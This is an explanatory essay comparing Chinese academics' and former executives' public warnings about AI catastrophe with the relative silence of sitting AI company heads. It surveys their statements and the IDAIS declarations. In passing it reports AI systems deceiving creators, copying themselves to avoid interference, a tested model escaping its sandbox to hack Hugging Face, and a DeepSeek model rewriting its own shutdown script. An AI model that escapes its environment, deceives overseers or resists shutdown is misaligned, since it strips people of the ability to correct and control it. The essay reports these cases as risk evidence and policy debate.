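# Why Chinese academics and former executives speak more freely about AI catastrophe than sitting CEOs

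## Who speaks, who stays quiet, and three possible reasons

Several prominent Chinese professors and former technology executives speak publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or society-wide harm. Most current heads of Chinese AI companies say little about it. At Baidu, which began as a search engine and became one of China's first large AI developers, a former top executive speaks publicly about the risk while the current head says little.

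Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019. He was responsible for self-driving cars, cloud computing, emerging business and technology, according to his Tsinghua University staff profile, *Ya-Qin Zhang*. He now holds a chair at Tsinghua, in Beijing, and is founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. He also signs statements on the risk of human extinction. In an interview with the *China Economic Times*, which the portal NetEase (网易) carried on 23 November 2026 as *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026), he counted a threat to humanity's survival among the dangers of large AI models. Robin Li, who co-founded Baidu, still runs it. Six days before Zhang's interview appeared, Li gave a financial warning to a summit of chief executives in Shenzhen. He said fears of an AI bubble could come true if heavy spending fails to raise businesses' profits, according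 to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

Li was speaking to a room of chief executives, where talk of profit is expected, and one speech is weak evidence of what he thinks about anything else. Still, the jobs the two men hold now might explain why one talks about extinction and the other about returns. Ignorance of the technology can hardly explain it, because they helped run the same company for five years.

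### The people

Four others belong in the same group as Zhang. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of Artificial Intelligence in June 2026, when the university published *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise (2024), lists him as director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and dean of its Schwarzman College. In 2023, Zeng Yi was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and director of its Brain-inspired Cognitive AI Lab. Zhang Hongjiang, once a chief technology officer in Microsoft's China business, was the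 founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, and joined the venture capital firm Source Code Capital in 2017.

Only the two Zhangs came to the subject from company management. Yao, Xue and Zeng made their careers in universities and academies, so leaving a company can't explain why they speak freely.

A sitting company head is someone now serving as chief executive, or as founder in charge, of a company that builds AI models. Li is both, and Baidu (2026) still described him as co-founder and chief executive in a product announcement on 12 November. Liang Wenfeng founded and leads DeepSeek, and Yang Zhilin founded and leads Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiled both in July among the people leading the country's top AI companies. Eddie Wu became chief executive of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group behind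 the Qwen models, in September 2023. Zhang Peng is chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company also called Z.ai. *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (王, 何 and colleagues, 2026), published by a Hunan news site, gave him that title when quoting him at a forum in Changsha on 9 November. Zhang does not fit the pattern of sitting heads staying quiet, because he has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

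A person's silence on a subject means less if they rarely speak in public. Liang rarely does, and Feng (2026) relied on a leaked transcript to describe his thinking in the *South China Morning Post* article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. If Liang has said little about extinction, that may only reflect his general reticence. Li launches products and speaks at summits, so the same gap in his record would mean more.

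### Two statements and a series of meetings

Much of the evidence on who speaks consists of signatures, so it matters what people were signing.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the CAIS statement on 30 May 2023. In its one sentence, signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk is the kind of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out. "Existential risk" is broader and also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Signatories commit to very little beyond the priority itself, since the statement includes no ban or deadline and assigns no task to any government.

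The brevity was deliberate. On the page that hosts the text, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts share the concern. They were trying, in other words, to make speaking cheaper. With American and British companies they largely succeeded. The list of notable signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opens with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its one line about China reads "AI professors from Chinese universities". Heads of companies can evidently sign such a thing while in office, at least in some places, and any account of the Chinese pattern has to allow for that. (Leaders of Meta did not sign either, so reticence at the top is no Chinese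 peculiarity.)

The Statement on Superintelligence is much more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A short preamble mentions possible human extinction, but only at the end of a list that begins with people becoming economically obsolete, so a person could sign out of worry about jobs or civil liberties.

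Signatories also disagree about how drastic the demand is. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026. He read the text as a proposal to require adequate safety measures before building a dangerous technology. A company head who wants to keep building could accept that reading. But the key word is "prohibition", and most readers will take it literally.

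The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together for several days to discuss the risks and issue a joint text. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner. None of the four runs an AI company. The research organisation FAR.AI organised the first meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house near Oxford. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI wrote that the aims were to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI and to inform talks between governments. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum now organises them. It began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's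 *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

Local organizations publicly partner on the meetings, as the Beijing Academy of AI did in Beijing, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The subject matter changes from year to year. The London participants wrote mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentioned loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, only in their closing lines. Zhang's institute at Tsinghua published the whole declaration in Chinese and English on its website (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026), which suggests that it did not find the text embarrassing.

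### Four levels of directness

Someone who talks about AI risk may want fewer software bugs or may expect human extinction. The following scale, created for this reference, separates these views and gives an invented example sentence for each level.

1. General talk of safety: "AI should be safe, reliable and good for people."
2. Naming loss of control: "We may build systems that nobody can correct or switch off."
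3. Naming extinction or human survival: "AI could kill everyone."
4. Calling for limits or a halt: "No company should train a stronger model until outside inspectors have approved it."

A call for limits counts as level 4 only if its reason is catastrophic risk, so a demand to keep chatbots away from children does not qualify. The CAIS statement is level 3 and the Statement on Superintelligence is level 4.

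The same person can take positions at different levels, so people can't simply be ranked from timid to bold. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the CAIS statement but declined to sign an open letter of the same year that asked developers to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In the interview that 网易 carried, he said he declined because if one company stops, others will seize the chance to speed up. Yet the dialogues he helped found have called for "red lines", limits that AI development must not cross. That call is also level 4, so he objects to one kind of limit rather than to everything at that level.

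### Three explanations and what each predicts

One possible reason a professor may go to level 3 or 4 while a company head stops at level 1 is the role, meaning the duties and limits of an office, whoever holds it. A chief executive speaks for employees and shareholders as well as for himself, and listeners will take any remark about extinction as the company's position. If the role explains the silence, the same person should start speaking after leaving office and go quiet after returning. The head of a laboratory with no customers should also be as silent as the head of Alibaba.

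Another possible reason is institutional cover, the protection speakers get when a university, an academy or a state-backed body lends them its standing and tacit permission. On this account, professors can speak while still in their posts because Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences backs them. A company head with similar backing should also be able to speak while in office, whereas an executive who retires to private life should stay quiet without an institution's protection.

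The last possible reason is commercial exposure, meaning what a speaker or the speaker's company could lose or gain in sales, investment or market value by talking about risk. If this explains the pattern, a company head with nothing to sell and no need to raise funds would speak freely, while a professor whose start-up is about to list on a stock exchange would speak carefully. This explanation is the hardest of the three to test because a warning may also help a company commercially, by making it look responsible or its product look powerful. It could therefore account for either speech or silence unless we specify in advance which one the incentive favors.

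| Case | Role | Institutional cover | Commercial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a company for a university | Starts speaking | Starts speaking | Starts speaking, if no stake remains |
| Leaves a company and joins no public body | Starts speaking | Stays quiet | Starts speaking, if no stake remains |
| Runs a company that sells AI, with a university or state body behind it | Stays quiet | Speaks | Stays quiet, if warnings cost sales |
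| Runs a company with no customers or investors to lose | Stays quiet | Stays quiet, unless a public body gives backing | Speaks |

Zhang Ya-Qin's career cannot show which of the three reasons is right. When he moved from Baidu to Tsinghua, he gave up his executive post, gained a university's backing and stopped answering for Baidu's sales, all within about a year, so any of the three could explain why he later spoke out. The timing also makes his case harder to interpret, because he left Baidu in 2019 but signed the CAIS statement in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI risk.

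Cases are informative when the explanations predict different behavior. DeepSeek once had almost no outsiders to please because Liang's hedge fund paid for it, but by November 2026 Tencent and the battery maker CATL had joined as investors, according to 鉅亨網's *#梁文鋒 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news feed. Zhang Peng's signature is also informative because Zhipu is a company with university backing.

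All three explanations also assume that company heads worry about as much as the professors do but keep quiet. Some may just think the risk is small, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

The people also don't divide neatly into academics and businessmen. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019, as 王 and colleagues recorded, and CNA chose to profile a founder, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, rather than the chief executive. Yang Zhilin was an assistant professor at Tsinghua while he ran Moonshot in 2024. Some of those who speak more freely also have business interests. Zhang Hongjiang's firm has invested in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so he has investments to consider when he speaks about extinction. According to his profile on Tsinghua University's website, Zhang Ya-Qin still chairs the alliance around Apollo, the self-driving platform that Baidu started,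 so he may still have an interest in Baidu's fortunes after leaving his job there. Company staff also take part in the dialogues. Li Hang, then head of research at ByteDance, attended the Beijing meeting in 2024 with Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, as Bit Wise reported.

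## What Chinese professors and former executives have said about AI catastrophe

### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang Ya-Qin's public warnings began mildly. In May 2023, he said that countries should put AI safety and responsibility above technical and industrial advances, which is level 1 on the scale of directness. He was speaking in *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, a clip of under two minutes from CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster. The same month he signed the CAIS statement, which is level 3. The Center for AI Safety lists him as a professor and dean at Tsinghua and does not mention Baidu. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zeng Yi and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, as two other Chinese experts among more than 370 early signatories. The list now also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor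 at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

Zhang Ya-Qin is at his most direct in texts that he wrote or signed with other people. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, sets out how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Its 25 authors include Zhang, Yao, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a Shanghai political scientist. The reward signal used to train an AI system captures only part of what its developers want, so the system may end up pursuing something else. It could then win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself to other servers to avoid interference. It might not need to scheme, because companies and armies that pay people to check an AI's decisions could lose out to rivals that have stopped checking. The paper says the outcome could include the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".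 It calls for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development (level 4).

Speaking for himself at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024, five months after the paper first appeared, Zhang proposed that AI developers spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk, Yicai Global reported. The paper had asked for at least a third of research and development budgets. Zhang told the forum that the risk was still manageable but would grow quickly as AI spread from information into physical machines and living things. He described three layers of risk. In the first, today's models produce errors and false information. In the second, robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces will carry those faults into the physical world. In the third, AI will spread through economic, financial and military systems.

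This is level 1, though it includes a figure, because he named neither loss of control nor extinction. The setting may partly explain his restraint. A research centre under the State Council hosted the forum at a state guesthouse, and Zhang shared the session with the global chairman of the accountancy firm PwC and an Australian mining executive, according to the organiser's record, China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). Or he may have picked a number he thought companies would accept.

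Zhang Ya-Qin has signed warnings about AI while remaining hopeful about its benefits. His Chinese essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (June 2024) called AI the greatest force for technological change of the age and presented his governance proposals as a way to make full use of it. In October 2025 he and Yao signed the Statement on Superintelligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. His signature counts as level 4. In March 2026 he told a Chinese business channel he was hopeful that within a decade or so people would need to work just two days a week for the same pay or more. He also expected robots to outnumber people by around 2035, the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, reported. The following month, in London, he signed a warning about AI-enabled attacks.

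Zhang's forecast is compatible with his warnings, because a technology powerful enough to shorten the working week by three days could also do enormous harm. He added that governance, ethics and human choices would decide how people use AI. His cheerfulness makes the warnings a little more credible, since a gloomy temperament can't explain them.

### Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi

Yao has signed nearly every statement but has said less in his own voice. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) takes the quotation from the *South China Morning Post*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that campaigns for international limits on AI. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate,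 so it had reason to pick the strongest lines it could find. Even so, Yao's own use of "existential" puts him at level 3. A month later, deception was the subject of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which was a partner in that meeting.

Zeng Yi is blunter than anyone else in the group. Briefing the UN Security Council in July 2023, he said there would be a risk, in both the short and the long term, of AI replacing humankind and causing its extinction. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He said almost the same thing at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, by which time he was a professor at Renmin University and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Chinese news site 观察者网 used the extinction line as its headline,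 *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng has also reached level 4. He signed the 2023 letter asking developers to pause. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he told a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk something irreversible.

Zeng's most detailed public remarks come from a panel that US Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill at the end of April 2026, which Zeng and Xue Lan joined from China. Pekingnology published the transcript as *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked whether people such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton were exaggerating when they gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Zeng sided with those who were worried, saying that nobody had scientific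 evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe or a practical way to do it. He added that he and Xue had both backed the statement against it.

Zeng told the panel that his institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human behaviour, and that AI therefore mirrors the people whose data trained it. This is a reason to expect AI to behave badly, but it doesn't show how badly. He also argued that provably safe AI may be impossible, citing theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that limit what mathematics can prove or compute. This overstates what follows from the theorems, which rule out a general method for settling every case but leave open the possibility of proving a particular system safe in some defined respect.

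Zeng's remedy is also unusual. He wants superintelligence to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, because he expects that it may become self-aware and that training it on human feedback, the current method, will then stop working. At the panel he politely disagreed with David Krueger, a Montreal researcher, who feared that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat animals. Zeng thought humans might first learn to treat animals better and then pass that lesson on to the superintelligence.

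### Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang

Xue Lan describes catastrophe as an administrative problem. At the March 2024 forum where Zhang Ya-Qin made his 10 percent proposal, Xue said that rules change more slowly than technology, and that officials sometimes don't know the technology's risks while companies don't know which ones worry officials. He added that preventing the misuse of AI costs much more than misusing it. In Washington two years later, he called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed geopolitics, uncertainty about the risks and the slow pace of governance.

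Xue was more direct in an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026, which Pekingnology translated. He sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption to society, and said that loss of control worried him most and that he thought it had already begun to emerge. He said humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems, and that AI must not reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers. These statements are level 2, and the last comes close to level 4. Xue was careful about a pause. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one, but when the interviewer asked if it could work, he talked about the danger of self-improvement instead.

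The joint texts Xue has signed are much stronger. As a co-author of the *Science* paper, he endorsed its sentence about extinction and its call for governments to be ready to halt development. His own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, also described the Washington panel in more alarming terms than he had used there, under the headline *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). A signature on a group text is weaker evidence of a person's views than an interview, because the signatory may accept some sentences for the sake of the rest. But Xue has chosen to sign such texts repeatedly.

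Zhang Hongjiang is a venture capital investor and former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. In *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, an interview he gave to the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global at a forum in Singapore in September 2026, he said the industry should spend less energy on making models more capable and more on testing whether they are reliable and secure. He had been alarmed by an incident that July, when an OpenAI model under test got out of its isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He was less concerned about the damage than that nobody had designed the model to do harm.

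He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He thought AI would be harder to supervise. Satellites and seismic stations can detect nuclear tests, whereas AI models are software. A small number of state institutions control most nuclear testing, but companies all over the world build AI and put commercial success first. He therefore wanted countries to coordinate and supervise AI across borders. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said. His position is level 3, and it comes close to level 4 because he wanted to move resources away from capability, though he didn't name a specific limit.

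### Three scientists on control

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, covers three senior figures whom Western media quote less often.

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of AI and teaches at Peking University. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that would outgrow human narrow-mindedness, while admitting that nobody knew whether people would meet angels or devils. He signed the 2023 pause letter, which puts him at level 4. Zhou Bowen, another former executive, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and once led AI at the online retailer JD.com. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance equally, like a 45-degree line on a graph. In the remarks Logogram collected, he mostly stays at level 1.

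Zhang Bo helped found the AI field in China. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, he told an internet conference in Wuzhen that people had lost control of machines while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines became as clever as humans. He has since said that people will lose control of any machine that surpasses them and that such machines need to be restricted, which moves him from level 2 to level 4.

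The directness scale is a poor guide to what people spend money on. Huang ranks above Zhou on the scale, but Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in China and finds that Huang's academy has produced little of it.

### Five joint statements

IDAIS participants have issued a statement at each of their five meetings. They first met at Ditchley Park on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and published their statement on 31 October, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the text in English and Chinese, and IDAIS files it under "Oxford". The signatories warned that terrorists might soon use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape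 human control, and that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross those lines.

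At the Beijing meeting of March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines for AI. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks" within "our lifetimes", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. On the second day they put the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials were enthusiastic, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, though IDAIS organised the meeting and is not a neutral source.

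IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice that September, calls AI safety a "global public good", meaning one that benefits every country and that no country can secure alone. It asks states to agree on how to respond to AI emergencies and to require developers to give assurances of safety. It also calls for research into verifying those assurances, with independent audits. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute reposted a Chinese account, Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which warns that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity.

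In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants wrote that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to make developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and they wanted an international body to help verify that nobody crosses the red lines. They also called for systems designed to be safe from the start. Senior Chinese officials and technology executives again heard the proposals in person.

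The London declaration of April 2026 addresses the nearest-term risks. Its signatories expected that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and they thought some damage was already likely. The full text, published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院), calls for a legal agreement under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release. For open-weight models in particular, which anyone can download and no developer can recall, the signatories proposed removing hazardous biological information from the training data. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

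The London text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It seems more likely that the signatories were focusing on the nearer threat of cyberattacks than that they had become more cautious politically. Their demands on developers are more specific than in 2023, and they presented the wave of cyberattacks as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control.

### Who signed

Twenty-five people from China signed at least one of the first four statements. The table sorts them by the posts they listed. Anyone with a company post counts under companies, even if they also teach, and a professor who also works at a state-backed laboratory counts under universities.

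| Meeting | University | State-backed lab or institute | Company | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing 2024 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Venice 2024 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Different people | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

The Venice row includes Zhang Ya-Qin. One list of that meeting's signatories omits him, but his IDAIS profile marks him as a signatory. The two people under "other" are Fu Ying, a former diplomat who named no employer, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

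Of the 25 people, 17 came from universities and state-backed bodies and six from companies. Four of the six came from developers of large models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. Zhang Peng was the only chief executive among these four. The other two were Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, and Edward Tian, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo.

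These numbers fit the idea that academics speak more freely than company heads, but the organisers decide whom to invite and set out to gather scientists. A missing name proves little. The organisers may not have asked that person, and Zhou Bowen isn't on the list even though he attended the Shanghai meeting, his laboratory was a partner in it, and two of his researchers signed.

### How much to spend on safety, and whether to stop

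The statement from the first IDAIS meeting calls for developers to spend one third of their research budgets on safety, in both the English and the Chinese versions. Press coverage from 2023 credits Chinese scientists with this request but gives the figure as 30 percent. The "30 per cent" comes from a news article that readers of the online forum LessWrong quoted alongside the full text, in a thread titled *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The statement is easy to confuse with the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which came out a week earlier and contains nearly the same demand. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the paper's figure on 24 October as "at least one third". Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin put their names to both texts.

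The speakers have not settled on how much to devote to AI risk. Zhang Ya-Qin's figure fell from a third to a tenth in five months. Huang wants as much invested in responding to risk as in development, though he doubts this will happen. Zhou's 45-degree line also implies roughly equal effort on the two.

They disagree more sharply about whether to pause AI development. Zeng and Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, while Zhang Ya-Qin refused because he feared a pause would give rivals an advantage. Huang has since moved towards Zhang's position without withdrawing his support for the letter. In a 2025 interview he said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields. Logogram points out that a six-month pause would at least interrupt the sharpening. Zhang Hongjiang accepts that if one country pauses, another may catch up, but unlike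 Zhang Ya-Qin, he concludes that countries have to stop treating AI as a contest that one of them wins.

Zhang Ya-Qin's position is unclear. His objection to the pause letter seems to apply equally to the prohibition he signed two years later, since a company or country that ignored the ban would gain from everyone else's obedience. The two positions could be consistent if he sees a difference between interrupting work already under way, as the letter would have done, and prohibiting systems that nobody had built. He may also expect governments to enforce a ban but not expect companies to keep a promise.

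Zeng and Zhang Bo differ over what a safe superintelligence would be like. Zeng hopes for one that is self-aware and kind, but Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. If Zhang Bo is right, the self-awareness Zeng hopes for would itself be dangerous.

### Speaking to foreigners and speaking at home

The group made several of its strongest statements in English, for foreign audiences. Zeng spoke about extinction at the United Nations, and American organisations ran both the CAIS statement and the Statement on Superintelligence. A sceptic could suspect that the group was insincere and wanted to make China look responsible or persuade its competitors to slow down.

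Logogram rejects the explanation that the three scientists it studied are performing for foreigners. Most of what it quotes from them is in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and much of it comes from speeches given to purely Chinese audiences and not publicised abroad. Foreigners would hardly notice such a performance, and it would mainly affect what Chinese readers think about AI.

The same reasoning applies to some of the better-known speakers, who raised the subject with Chinese audiences. Zhang Ya-Qin listed a threat to human survival among AI's dangers in a Chinese newspaper, while his English remarks to CGTN stayed at level 1. Xue named loss of control as his greatest worry in *People's Daily*. Speaking to one of the paper's commentators, Zeng argued for slowing down.

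The joint statements are weaker evidence, but they support the same conclusion. Nobody toned down the warning from the first IDAIS meeting for Chinese readers. In the English text, AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese version uses 将, which normally means "will". One word is limited evidence, because the translations differ in other places too. The English version of the London declaration refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese version to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

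Zeng probably gave his World Peace Forum speech in English to an international audience. In the Chinese report, he rules out AI that is "mathematically possibly safe", which looks like a mistranslation of "provably", the word he had used in Washington. But the editors who put extinction in the headline were writing for readers in China.

If the Washington panel was meant to win people over, it went badly. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard.

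Speaking at home doesn't prove sincerity. Logogram thinks some Chinese experts take up AI safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, and considers this most likely when their interest is recent and thin. That doesn't fit Zeng and Huang well, since both have returned to the subject for years. The warnings also don't look like a line that every professor must repeat. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on Tsinghua's own website, described scientists and policymakers in Shanghai nodding gravely as Hinton spoke about threats to human survival, and argued that their apparent agreement hid a "profound paradox".

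## What sitting heads of Chinese AI companies have said, and how far the gap is real

Sitting company heads have said far less about catastrophic risk than the professors have. In public they mostly discuss customers, chips and competition with the United States. Silence is hard to interpret, so the most useful evidence comes from occasions when someone gave them a chance to talk about danger.

### Robin Li

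Li had a similar opening in November 2025, at the Baidu World conference in Beijing. Campbell (2026), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, asked him whether the United States was being reckless by dropping safeguards to win a race. Li said there should be guardrails, which is level 1 on the scale of directness, but the rest of his answer was about the harm regulation can do. He said regulators can hardly understand the technology better than the people building it, so they should stay half a step behind and watch how it develops before writing the right rules. He said rules that run ahead of the technology would be a "speed bump for innovation".

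This is an argument against much of what the professors ask for at level 4. The IDAIS statements call for developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and a regulator who stays half a step behind can't require that.

Li also brought up the 2023 pause letter unprompted. He recalled that American opinion leaders had called AI very dangerous and wanted a six-month delay, but that "nothing really happened in China", where he said people talk less about regulation and the government regulates anyway. He was right about the regulation, but Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun had both signed the letter, so some of China's best-known AI scientists shared the worry.

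The main harm he discussed was unemployment. He expected AI to put pressure on jobs in the near term and create more jobs later, and he mentioned the data-labelling centres that Baidu had helped cities set up.

Li may say little about extinction because he doubts that superintelligence, the technology that would cause it, is possible. He told Campbell that he doesn't think much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person, and that he wasn't convinced one model could ever be better than everyone at everything. But he has little basis for confidence about AI's limits, since he also said, when Campbell asked about the next ten years, that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined how powerful AI would become.

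The interview is limited evidence because *Time* condensed it and Campbell asked about chips, robotaxis, jobs and electricity, but never about loss of control or extinction. Western reporters routinely ask the heads of American laboratories about these risks. Li might have said more if someone had asked him directly.

### Liang Wenfeng and the people who work for him

Most of what is known about Liang's views comes through other people. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that he repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. Feng said the transcript that leaked in July gave the same impression, of a man pursuing an ultimate goal over short-term gains. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reported that the remarks that spread online concerned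 DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia's chips and China's lag in AI.

The closest thing to a warning under Liang's name is a DeepSeek technical paper he co-wrote, which calls the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) "untrustworthy". Thorbecke (2026) cited it in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* as a sign that Chinese companies know about the problem. The statement is level 1, and it is weak evidence of Liang's own view because it is one line in a paper written by a group.

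DeepSeek has gone further on AI risk as a company than its founder has in person. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. Until then, it had usually let anyone download its models. Under the policy, it will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, the files people need to run the model themselves. It will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The most capable models will have to meet safety conditions before DeepSeek releases their weights, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reported.

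The policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. About a week earlier, Concordia had reported that, in testing, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them. A model that interferes with its own shutdown is a small-scale example of loss of control, so the company was dealing with a level 2 problem. But the scale of directness measures what people say, and the policy is an unsigned document that limits DeepSeek's own releases, not a public warning from Liang.

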